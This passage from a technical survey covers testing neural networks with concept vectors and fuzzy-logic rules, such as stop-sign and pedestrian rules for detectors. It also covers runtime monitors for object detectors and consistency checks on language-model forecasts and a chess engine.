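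The similarities between concepts may be more stable across layers than the individual concept vectors. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports that a concept's vector loses its direction over about 10 or 11 layers, but the table of similarities between all concepts in one layer correlates at 0.98 to 0.99 with the same table in another layer. If this also holds for image networks, a test like "arm is nearer to leg than to eye" depends less on the choice of layer than TCAV does.

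### The dispute over directions

All these tests rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. The strong version applies to every feature a network uses, and the weak version only to some.

Much of the theory comes from Kiho Park and colleagues, who studied pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". They showed that, if angles are measured in a suitable way, the same direction describes how the pairs differ, lets a linear model detect the concept, and can be added as a vector to change it. They found such directions for gender, translation and other concepts in the language model LLaMA 2. They later studied hierarchies of concepts and found that the vector for "animal" was orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

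Lee and colleagues object that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas most researchers look for concepts in the middle layers. They also argue that finding orthogonal vectors for unrelated concepts proves little, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) confirms that the hierarchical arrangement is real, but explains it by how often words appear near each other in text, which doesn't require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search for hierarchies to earlier layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which Park's method can't handle.

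The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. A single direction cannot capture this order, because the last day of the week has to be next to the first. The researchers also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for calculations such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

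Four papers from 2026 continue the argument over whether networks represent concepts as directions or as curved structures. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a language model that represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, which many of its attention components build together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that sparse autoencoders break such curves into many overlapping features, and argues that researchers should study the whole structures instead. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* defends the view that concepts are directions. It recovers curved arrangements of colours using only how strongly a few linear features are active together, so a curve need not rule out underlying linear features. *Spokes, not a Ring* disputes the claim that weekdays are arranged in a circle. It swaps all seven days into the same texts to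 test whether points between two days are positions on a ring or days shifted by their context.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) develops a possible compromise, that concepts are directions only locally, as a curved road is nearly straight over a few metres. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but directions are a good approximation for some features. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

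That is enough for a tester, who only needs to know whether a direction works for "arm" in one layer of one detector. Some useful concepts probably need more than one direction. For example, a single vector can separate pedestrians "facing left" from those "facing right", but it can't represent the full circle of angles a pedestrian can face.

### Human similarity as a standard

The detector's hidden layers probably reflect something that arms and legs have in common if "arm" is nearer to "leg" than to "eye" in several layers, both after whitening and in comparison with vectors from shuffled labels. The test does not show what they have in common, which could be their long shape, their movement or the clothing that covers them. A failed test can be more informative, because if "arm" is nearer to "lamp post" than to "leg", a tester has a good reason to check how the detector handles people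 standing beside posts.

However, the similarities that people notice may not suit the task. A 3 and an 8 look alike, but a network that reads speed limits has to keep them well apart. A mannequin looks like a person but can't walk into the road. Someone in a wheelchair looks different from someone walking, but a self-driving car has to brake for both.

A network may also use concepts that people wouldn't think of. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear models applied to its hidden layers could tell black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers instead looked for "my piece" and "your piece", as seen by the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%. Someone who had tested only the colours might have concluded that the network hardly represented the board.

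The comparisons should therefore follow from the task's correct answers. For a network that only reports whether a person is present, an arm, a leg and an eye all lead to the same answer, so there is little reason to require that "arm" be nearer to "leg" than to "eye". Schwalbe's detector also has to draw a box that includes outstretched limbs, so the similarity people see between arms and legs matters for its task.

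## Writing logical rules with degrees of truth

Comparing concept vectors shows how a hidden layer arranges "arm" and "leg" in general, but not whether the network's outputs for a single image are consistent with each other. The traffic-sign classifier might encode "red" and "octagonal" well and still classify a red octagon as "no entry". To catch this error, a tester needs a rule that connects the concepts and a way to score the rule when the network is only fairly confident about each concept.

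### Rules from people and rules from networks

People can write rules before they look at the network. Schwalbe and colleagues draw on laws, physical constraints and typical anatomy, with examples such as "cars usually have wheels" and "a person on top of a bike is usually a cyclist". They warn that assumptions about anatomy can bring human bias into the check and lead to unfair safety guarantees. For instance, a rule that every person has two legs would flag correct detections of people who have lost a leg.

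The stop-sign rule comes from *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025). It says that being red and octagonal is sufficient for a sign to be a stop sign. The paper also gives a necessary condition, "not octagonal implies not a stop sign". The classifier breaks the first rule if it recognises the colour and shape of a stop sign but outputs a different class. It breaks the second if it outputs "stop" for a sign it recognises as round.

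A tester can also extract rules from a trained network and read them. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, did this with collages of faces. Half the pictures had eyes, nose and mouth in their usual places, and the other half had them mixed up. Three image classifiers learned to tell the two kinds apart with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then extracted rules in four steps:

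1. They trained concept models for eyes, nose and mouth on the hidden layers.
2. They turned each mask into a position, by taking the centre of the largest patch of marked pixels (or of the two largest patches for the eyes).
3. They computed how the parts lay relative to each other, for example whether the nose was above the mouth.
4. They gave descriptions of 100 pictures to Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Aleph picks a picture that the network calls a face, writes the most specific rule that fits it, and then drops conditions to cover more faces while avoiding the other pictures. It repeats this until the rules cover all the faces.

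The resulting rule for the classifier VGG16 is that a picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. That part must be an eye, the only kind left. The rule matched the network's answer on all but eight of 1,998 pictures, giving a rate of agreement, or fidelity, of 99.60%. Fidelity was 99.75% for ResNeXt-50, with the same rule, and 99.05% for AlexNet, with a slightly different one.

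High fidelity is weak evidence that a network classifies pictures the way the rule does. These networks were almost always right, so any rule that sorts the pictures correctly must also agree with them on almost every picture. New kinds of pictures would test the rule better. For example, a face with one eye still counts as a face under VGG16's rule, so if the network classified such pictures as non-faces, the rule would be an incomplete description of the network. The method also assumes one nose, one mouth and two eyes of roughly constant size, so it would need changes to handle street scenes, where the number of pedestrians varies.

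The stop-sign and pedestrian rules state what the network's outputs should be, so a program can score the network against them directly. A rule extracted from the network describes only what the network does.

### Exceptions and confidences

Few rules about the visible world hold without exception. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the example of the rule that ravens are black, which fails for a raven covered in red paint. A mannequin has arms but is not a person, and a red octagon on a T-shirt is not a stop sign. A single exception should not make a useful rule count as completely false.

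The network's outputs also express degrees of confidence. Fuzzy logic preserves these degrees by giving each statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and it calculates the truth value of a rule from those of its parts. If a tester instead rounded each confidence at a threshold of 0.5 and applied ordinary Boolean logic, 0.51 and 0.99 would count the same.

### AND, OR, NOT and implication

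A t-norm is a function that extends AND to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The order and grouping of its inputs must not matter, raising an input must never lower the result, and "a and 1" must equal a. The result therefore never exceeds the smaller input. Raising b to 1 can't lower the result and makes it equal to a, so "a and b" is at most a. By the same argument, it is at most b.

Many functions meet these conditions. Schwalbe and colleagues use the three best known, the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product t-norms, from which one can build every continuous t-norm.

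The other operations follow from AND. "Not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) defines an implication as a function that matches Boolean logic when its inputs are 0 or 1, never rises as the condition becomes truer, and never falls as the conclusion becomes truer. Two common kinds are strong implication, which defines "a implies b" as "not a, or b", and residuated implication, which defines it as the largest truth value c for which "a and c" is no truer than b.

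| Operation | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a and b | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | ab |
| a or b | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) | a + b − ab |
| a implies b, strong | max(1 − a, b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 − a + ab |
| a implies b, residuated | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |

Logicians often define negation differently. In the basic logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes, "not a" means "a implies false", with residuated implication. This is again 1 − a in Łukasiewicz logic, but in the other two it is 0 whenever a is above 0. A confidence of 0.01 in "arm" would then make "no arm" completely false, so 1 − a is the better choice for noisy network outputs.

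### The stop-sign rule in numbers

Suppose the concept models give a sign a confidence of 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal", while the classifier's confidence in "stop sign" is 0.3. In product logic, "red and octagonal" has a truth value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Under strong implication, the rule "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign" then has a truth value of 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496.

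| Logic | "Red and octagonal" | Rule, strong implication | Rule, residuated implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.496 | 0.417 |
| Boolean, threshold 0.5 | True | False | False |

If the confidence in "stop sign" rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the Boolean result would jump from false to true, while the product score would rise only from 0.633 to 0.647. Gödel logic has no such jump here, but it discards much of the information, since its score stays at 0.3 for any confidence in "red" between 0.7 and 1.

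### The trap in residuated implication

Both kinds of implication seem reasonable in this example, but in Gödel and product logic they give very different scores when both inputs are small. For a pixel of empty road, a network might reasonably output a confidence of 0.02 for "arm" and 0.01 for "person". Residuated implication still scores "arm implies person" at only 0.01 in Gödel logic and 0.5 in product logic, while strong implication gives about 0.98 in both. In Łukasiewicz logic the two implications are the same, and the score is 0.99.

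If noise swapped the two confidences, every residuated score would be 1. A meaningless difference of 0.01 can therefore move the Gödel score across almost the whole scale. Most pixels in a street scene show neither an arm nor a person, so this sensitivity would cause many false alarms. Schwalbe and colleagues tried setting concept confidences below 0.005 to zero, but residuated implication still produced too many false alarms.

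Logicians have good reasons to prefer residuated implication for deduction. It always makes "a implies a" completely true, whereas strong implication in Gödel logic gives it a value of 0.5 when a is 0.5. With residuated implication, the conjunction of a and "a implies b" is also never truer than b. For a tester who is scoring outputs rather than deriving new statements, an implication that stays stable near zero is more useful.

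### "For all" and "there exists"

The pedestrian rule applies to every pixel, so a score for the whole image needs a way to calculate "for all". The natural way is to join all the pixels with AND, which means taking the minimum in Gödel logic and multiplying in product logic. Another option is the mean. Two images of 1,000 pixels show the difference:

| "For all" as | One pixel at 0, the others at 1 | Every pixel at 0.999 |
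|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.999 |
| Product | 0 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The mean hides the one bad pixel, which is harmless if the pixel is noise but dangerous if it is all the image shows of a distant pedestrian. With the minimum, a single exception determines the result, which is a problem for rules that only usually hold. The product penalises large images because small doubts about many pixels compound.

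Van Krieken and colleagues describe a compromise between the mean and the minimum, which they use for training networks but which also works for testing them. The formula subtracts each truth value from 1 to get an error, raises the errors to a power p, averages them, takes the p-th root and subtracts the result from 1. With p = 1 it gives the mean, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. With p = 10, the image with one bad pixel scores 0.50 and the other image still scores 0.999.

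"There exists" joins the pixels with OR, so in Gödel logic it is the maximum of their truth values. The mean can be too low, since an arm that fills 10 of 1,000 pixels with full confidence would give "there is an arm" a truth value of only 0.01. Product logic can give a value that is too high. If all 1,000 pixels have a confidence of 0.01, it gives "there is an arm" a truth value of 0.99996, while the maximum is 0.01. Schwalbe and colleagues chose the maximum because it gives the lowest value of any fuzzy OR that could be used for "there exists".

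The mean can also be misleading when a rule concerns only part of an image. Suppose the rule fails completely on a region of 100 pixels in an image of 10,000. The mean over the region is 0. But if the tester writes the rule as "for all pixels, being in the region implies that the rule holds", the 9,900 pixels outside the region each count as true, and the mean is 0.99. The minimum and the product give 0 for both versions. Restricting the mean to the relevant pixels avoids the problem.

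### Building the pedestrian rule pixel by pixel

Schwalbe and colleagues use a wider version of the rule for eyes, "heads and limbs belong to a person". For each pixel position p, it is:

IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

IsBodyPart(p) joins the outputs of the concept models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles with OR.

The detector supplies the other side as boxes. Each pixel inside a box gets the detector's confidence in that box, and pixels outside all boxes get 0. Where boxes overlap, OR combines their values. The result is a mask called IsPerson.

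The simplest version of the rule compares the two masks at the same pixel. With strong implication in product logic, typical pixels might score as follows:

| What the pixel shows | IsBodyPart | IsPerson | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm of a detected person | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Arm of a missed person | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Chest of a missed person | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Empty road | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |

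The concept models detect no body part on the chest, so it scores almost as well as the road. A missed person's arm also passes if it lies inside the box around someone else, because the formula is satisfied by any detected person at that pixel.

Comparing single pixels causes false alarms at the edges of boxes. Concept masks are coarse, so an enlarged arm mask often spills over the edge, and the pixels just outside then seem to show an arm without a person. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore define the right-hand side with a closeness relation:

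IsPartOfAPerson(p) = there exists a pixel q such that IsPerson(q) and CloseBy(p, q)

CloseBy(p, q) = exp(−d²/(2σ²))

Here d is the distance between the pixels, and σ sets how quickly closeness decreases with distance. With σ = 6, closeness is 1 at distance 0, about 0.80 at 4 pixels and 0.14 at 12. Schwalbe and colleagues give σ ≈ 2.77 for a truth value of 0.8 at 4 pixels, but their formula gives 0.35 for that setting. To save memory, they set closeness to 0 for pixels outside a small window.

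Suppose a pixel with an "arm" confidence of 0.7 lies 4 pixels outside a box with a confidence of 0.9. Without closeness, the rule scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With closeness, the nearest pixel in the box gives IsPartOfAPerson a truth value of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the score rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.80. However, a larger σ also makes it easier for the arm of an undetected child to count as part of the adult next to them.

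Applying "for all" to the pixel scores gives the image's logical consistency score, and applying it again across a test set gives a score for the network.

A rule in the other direction, "a person should have a body part", can reveal false detections. For each box, the condition is that some pixel is in the box, and the conclusion is that some pixel is in the box and shows a body part. If the detector's confidence in a box is 0.9 but the highest body-part confidence inside it is 0.1, product logic multiplies the two to give the conclusion a truth value of 0.09. The rule's truth value is then 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.18.

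### Degrees of truth and probabilities

A truth value of 0.8 means something different from a probability of 80%. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) explain in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* that degrees of truth apply to vague statements, which can be partly true, while probabilities apply to statements that are either true or false. If the paint on an old stop sign has faded to pink, someone who knows its exact colour can still say that "this sign is red" is only partly true. "This is a stop sign" is either true or false, so a confidence of 0.3 in it expresses uncertainty about a fact.

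Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. In fuzzy logic, the truth values of "red" and "octagonal" determine the truth value of "red and octagonal". The probability of both features also depends on how often they occur together. If their separate probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of both can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8, and it is 0.72 if they are independent.

These are the Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product results, and the scores for the whole rule match probabilities in the same way. The rule is equivalent to "not red, or not octagonal, or a stop sign", and these three parts have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that at least one of them is true is at least 0.3, the largest of the three, and at most 0.6, their sum. The Gödel score of 0.3 is therefore the lowest probability that fits the three confidences, and the Łukasiewicz score of 0.6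 is the highest. The product score of 0.496 is correct if the three statements are independent, but they are not independent for traffic signs, because nearly every red octagon is a stop sign.

If the rule always holds on the road, "stop sign" must be at least as probable as "red and octagonal", which has a probability of at least 0.7. The confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 therefore can't all be correct probabilities, whichever logic the tester uses.

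In probabilistic logic, every statement is still either true or false, but it also has a probability. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes this as a layer on top of Boolean logic. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) notes that the probabilistic approach suits neural networks, because they learn conditional probabilities in training. Fuzzy logic may need less computation, but its results are harder to interpret. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) describes methods that combine fuzzy logic with probability by taking independent probabilities as inputs.

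Hájek and colleagues combine probability with degrees of truth by treating "the sign is probably red" as a vague statement, whose degree of truth can be the probability that the sign is red. Fuzzy logic can then join "probably red" and "probably octagonal", but the result should not be read as the probability that the sign is both red and octagonal. On this reading, a logical consistency score measures how consistent the network's confidences are with one another.

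Bad calibration is a problem whether confidences are read as probabilities or as degrees of truth. As probabilities, badly calibrated confidences are wrong. As degrees of truth, confidences should at least rise as the statement becomes truer, and Schwalbe and colleagues say bad calibration violates this fundamental assumption. A rule also compares confidences from different models, so their scales have to match. Suppose the model for "octagonal" is right only 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Replacing 0.8 with 0.4 raises the product score of the stop-sign rule from 0.496 to 0.748, so an apparent contradiction becomes a mild doubt. Moving the alarm threshold can't correct this in general, because the error affects only one of the three inputs.

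### Is the choice of logic arbitrary?

The same three confidences produced scores of 0.3, 0.496 and 0.6, so a network might pass or fail depending on the t-norm, a choice unrelated to traffic signs. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) contrasts fuzzy logic, which has many t-norms, with probability theory, which has one standard form. It adds that probabilistic logic still requires choosing a probability distribution. For the stop-sign rule, the result ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the distribution, the same range as with the t-norms.

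All three logics match Boolean logic when every input is 0 or 1, and they stay close to each other near those values, so the choice between them matters most when the network's confidences are far from 0 and 1. With confidences of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the stop-sign rule scores 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03 under the three logics.

For AND, Łukasiewicz logic always gives the lowest value and Gödel logic the highest, with product logic in between. The order is reversed for OR and strong implication. A tester who would rather have a false alarm than miss an error might therefore choose Gödel logic, which gives the stop-sign rule its lowest score.

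However, this order may not hold for a complete rule, so a tester has to work it out for each one. Suppose the five body-part models each have a confidence of 0.1 at a pixel, and the detector finds no person there. OR gives IsBodyPart a truth value of 0.1 in Gödel logic, 0.41 in product logic and 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic. The pedestrian rule then scores 0.9, 0.59 and 0.5, so Gödel logic is now the most lenient.

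Wording can matter as much as the choice of logic. In Boolean logic, "red and octagonal and red" is equivalent to "red and octagonal". In Łukasiewicz logic, repeating "red" lowers the truth value of the condition from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises the score of the rule from 0.6 to 0.7. Repetition has no effect in Gödel logic, but other Boolean laws fail there. For example, "red or not red" has a truth value of only 0.5 when "red" is 0.5.

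A score such as 0.496 therefore means little until the tester knows the rule's typical scores on images the network gets right and on images it gets wrong. The tester can use labelled validation images to find these scores and to try several logics, quantifiers and alarm thresholds. The tester can then keep the combination that best separates errors from correct outputs and measure its performance on other images.

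## Running rule checks on trained models

Schwalbe describes three uses for a rule such as "heads and limbs belong to a person". Its average truth value over a data set gives the network a single score. Its truth value for each image helps people choose which images to inspect. When the network runs in a moving car, a low truth value can raise an alarm. These uses don't require labels for the people in new images. Testers need labels only to train the concept models, choose an alarm threshold and find out how often the alarms are right.

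Schwalbe and colleagues tried all three uses on COCO photographs with Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, using their concept models for five body parts.

### One score for a data set

Depending on the logic, the two detectors scored between 0.975 and 0.994 on the whole data set. We can learn little about the detectors from these high scores, because most pixels show no body part. The rule is vacuously true for those pixels whatever the detector does, and they dominate the average.

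Suppose body parts cover 2% of the pixels, and the concept models give a confidence of 0.8 there and 0 elsewhere. A detector that never reports a person then scores 0.2 on the body parts and 1 on the other pixels, for an average of 0.984. EfficientDet scored 0.977 with calibrated concept models and product logic, so this useless detector could appear more consistent. A detector that draws one fully confident box around the whole of every picture would score 1. Any detector would also score 1 if its concept models found no body parts, so improving the concept models can lower the score.

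If the average includes only pixels where the concept models detect a body part, the useless detector scores 0.2. Testers can also calculate the score that a detector with no output would get on the same images and use it as a baseline.

Differences between networks' scores are more informative than the scores themselves. In product logic with calibration, Mask R-CNN scored 0.009 below 1 and EfficientDet 0.023 below, about 2.5 times as far. EfficientDet scored worse with every version of the rule. It is also the less accurate detector, with a set IoU for people of 0.684, compared with 0.810 for Mask R-CNN. But two networks are too few to establish that more accurate networks follow the rule more consistently, and differences between their concept models also affect the scores.

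### Picking images for inspection

Testers only need to rank the images to find ones worth inspecting, so it doesn't matter that all the scores are close to 1. Schwalbe and colleagues left out pixels where the rule was almost completely true, so that large backgrounds would not hide small errors. They then looked at the images with the lowest scores.

Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an object or the person's own body separated the visible parts. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed some people whose faces were only slightly hidden by the viewing angle, an object or the edge of the picture.

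The researchers deliberately chose the worst images, so these findings don't show how common the errors are. They do suggest a test for the requirement "do not miss a half-hidden pedestrian". A tester could collect new pictures of people with slightly hidden faces and measure EfficientDet's miss rate on them.

### Alarms for missed people

The monitor gives each pixel a value of 1 minus the rule's truth value. Single pixels are noisy, so Schwalbe and colleagues averaged these values over every 33-by-33-pixel window, with sides about as long as a typical head is high in the test images. The highest average is the image's alarm value, and the monitor raises an alarm if this value reaches a threshold.

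In the test of the monitor, an image counted as faulty if, according to the labels, the detector had missed at least half the pixels in some window. By this definition, 27.7% of the images were faulty. Precision is the share of alarms raised on faulty images, and recall is the share of faulty images that raise an alarm. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUC is the probability that a random faulty image has a higher alarm value than a random faultless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

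| Detector | Logic | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | F1 at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Boolean | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 |
| Mask R-CNN | Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 |
| Mask R-CNN | Product, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Boolean | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 |
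| EfficientDet D1 | Product, calibrated | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 |

Fuzzy logic helps considerably at the default threshold of 0.5, but very little once the threshold is tuned. For EfficientDet, the best F1 rises only from 0.749 to 0.755. Fuzzy logic is therefore mainly useful when testers have no labelled images for tuning, or when a tuned threshold doesn't carry over to new conditions.

The default threshold probably works badly because body parts are often smaller than the window. If a missed forearm covers 300 of the window's 1,089 pixels and each of those pixels has an alarm value of 0.8, the window's average is only 0.22.

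Even the tuned results are less impressive than they look. If 27.7% of the images are faulty, a monitor that always raises an alarm has a precision of 0.277, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.434. The best F1 for Mask R-CNN is not much higher. EfficientDet seems to have had many more faulty images, because its scores on F10, which gives recall much more weight than F1 does, match those of a constant alarm when about 58% of the images are faulty. A constant alarm would then have an F1 of about 0.74, close to the 0.755 in the table.

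Schwalbe and colleagues report two possible monitor settings for EfficientDet. One has a recall of at least 0.98 and a precision of at least 0.60. If 580 of 1,000 images are faulty, a monitor that just meets these figures raises an alarm on about 950 images, including about 380 of the 420 faultless ones. The other setting has a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.1. A monitor that just meets those figures would catch about 58 of the faulty images, with about three false alarms. It misses most errors, but a braking system could act on its alarms.

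The test also doesn't check whether an alarm is in the right place. An image counts as a success if the monitor reacts to a tree on the left while the detector misses a person on the right. Scoring individual pixels avoids this problem and gave an AUC of about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet, again with almost no difference between Boolean and fuzzy logic.

The reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", is a check for false boxes. For Mask R-CNN, its AUC was 0.93, but its best F1 was only 0.25. Because 1.6% of the boxes were false, even a low rate of false alarms on correct boxes produced more false alarms than true ones. For EfficientDet, only 0.03% of the boxes were false, and the best F1 was 0.118 with Boolean logic and about 0.08 with the fuzzy versions.

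After an alarm, the system can lower its confidence in the detection, run a different computation, or let a later component discard or replace the output. Because the rule gives a value for each pixel, the system can also ignore alarms far from the car's path.

### Why an alarm goes off

An alarm means that the detector's output, the concept masks and the rule don't fit together, but any of the three could be at fault. A reviewer can find the cause by looking at the place that raised the alarm:

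1. If there is no body part there, the concept model is wrong. It may have mistaken a branch for an arm.
2. If there is a body part but it doesn't belong to a real person, the rule is false in this case. The arm may belong to a mannequin.
3. If it belongs to a real person whom the detector missed, the detector is wrong.
4. If the detector found the person, the mask and the box probably don't line up. An arm mask that spills over the edge of a box can cause this.

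Only the third case requires a better detector. The others require a better concept model, an exception to the rule or a more tolerant comparison of positions.

The mix of causes also affects a monitor's scores. Suppose 45 of 100 alarms come from detector errors and 55 from other causes. If retraining the detector removes 25 of its errors, 20 of the remaining 75 alarms are correct, and precision falls from 45% to 27%. It falls because there are fewer errors to find, even though the monitor is no worse. This may partly explain why the monitor had a higher F1 on EfficientDet, the weaker detector.

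### Monitors with a second source of information

A concept model that reads the detector's hidden layers may overlook the same things as the detector, which a separate model can avoid. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built a monitor that uses only the detector's input image and its boxes. It checks each box in four steps:

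1. Cut the box out of the image.
2. Apply a filter that keeps edges but removes most effects of colour and lighting.
3. Give the result to a small concept bottleneck model, which looks for parts such as heads, arms, wheels and doors, then decides between classes such as "person" and "car".
4. Raise an alarm if this class differs from the detector's.

The filter raised the concept model's accuracy from 34.6% to 84.7% in artificial fog, but lowered it from 89.3% to 87.4% on clear pictures of people.

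Keser and colleagues tested the monitor on boxes that the detector SqueezeDet produced for images in KITTI, a collection of driving images. They then trained the monitor further on boxes labelled as correct or false from about 3,700 other KITTI images.

| Class | Precision before further training | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
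| Pedestrian | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The monitor found almost none of the false pedestrian boxes before further training and 95% of them afterwards. This result is hard to judge without knowing what share of all the pedestrian boxes were false. If the share was close to 72%, flagging every pedestrian box as false would have done about as well. The further training also adapts the monitor to one detector's mistakes, so testers should check it again whenever the detector changes.

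Wrong labels can distort such figures, as another trial shows. The detector YOLOv5 drew about 3,000 "person" boxes on COCO that overlapped no labelled person, and the monitor raised an alarm for only 4% of them. Keser and colleagues looked at more than 50 of the remaining boxes and found that most were cases of missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels, so the monitor had often been right not to raise an alarm.

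This monitor checks only the boxes that the detector draws, so it can't find a pedestrian who has no box. *TRIM* (2026) notes that checking the detector's confidence doesn't solve this problem either, because a missed object may leave no candidate detection. Its monitor for laser-based detectors instead tracks statistics of the hidden activations over time. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses knowledge from foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to look for missed objects, aiming to catch failures in which the detector's own activations look normal.

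*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a monitor that checks predictions against physical measurements. It calculates the radar reflections that a vehicle with the predicted position, size and heading should produce, and compares them with the actual ones. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, check rules about what has happened up to the present. After one round of training and calibration, their monitor can check any rule from a given family, with a statistical guarantee, so it suits safety rules that change after a system goes into use.

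Rules can also describe the conditions in which a detector is unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns such conditions from data as readable fuzzy rules. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses a vision-language model to evaluate statements about concepts in another vision network.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a driving model's verbal explanation of its decision matches its planned path. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an F1 of 0.61 when it received the path only as coordinates relative to the car. On a curved road, a car that stays in its lane still moves sideways relative to its starting direction, which can look like a contradiction of "keep to the lane". Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised the F1 to 0.82. A model with 4 billion parameters reached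 0.71 with the lane information, so this information mattered more than the size of the judge.

### Consistency checks on language models

Rule checks can find errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one answer is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. The tester doesn't need any knowledge of the model's internals.

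The probabilities of a statement and its negation, for example, must add up to 1. Fluri and colleagues measure a violation as the distance between the sum and 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, and 0.7 that half or fewer will be. The sum is 1.2, so the violation is 0.2.

They tested two OpenAI models on this rule and three others. Rephrasing a question should not change the answer. Some forecasts, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, should move in only one direction. Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2, using a measure suited to each rule.

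| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rephrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a test that repeated identical questions, randomness in the answers explained less than a fifth of these large violations. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced large negation violations to 2.9%. But violations rose to 17.3% for rephrasing and 68.6% for Bayes' rule, so passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others.

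The same approach works on systems that outperform people, such as Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should not change the program's evaluation, which ranges from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search for failures found up to nine times as many large changes as random sampling.

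### Measuring inconsistency as a betting profit

A difference of 0.1 matters more for a rare event than for an even chance. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, account for this by treating a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. Their measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For probabilities p for a statement and q for its negation, it is

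V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p + q = 1, the two square roots add up to 1 and V is 0. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, p + q differs from 1 by 0.1 and V is about 0.01. If p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, p + q also differs from 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.057.

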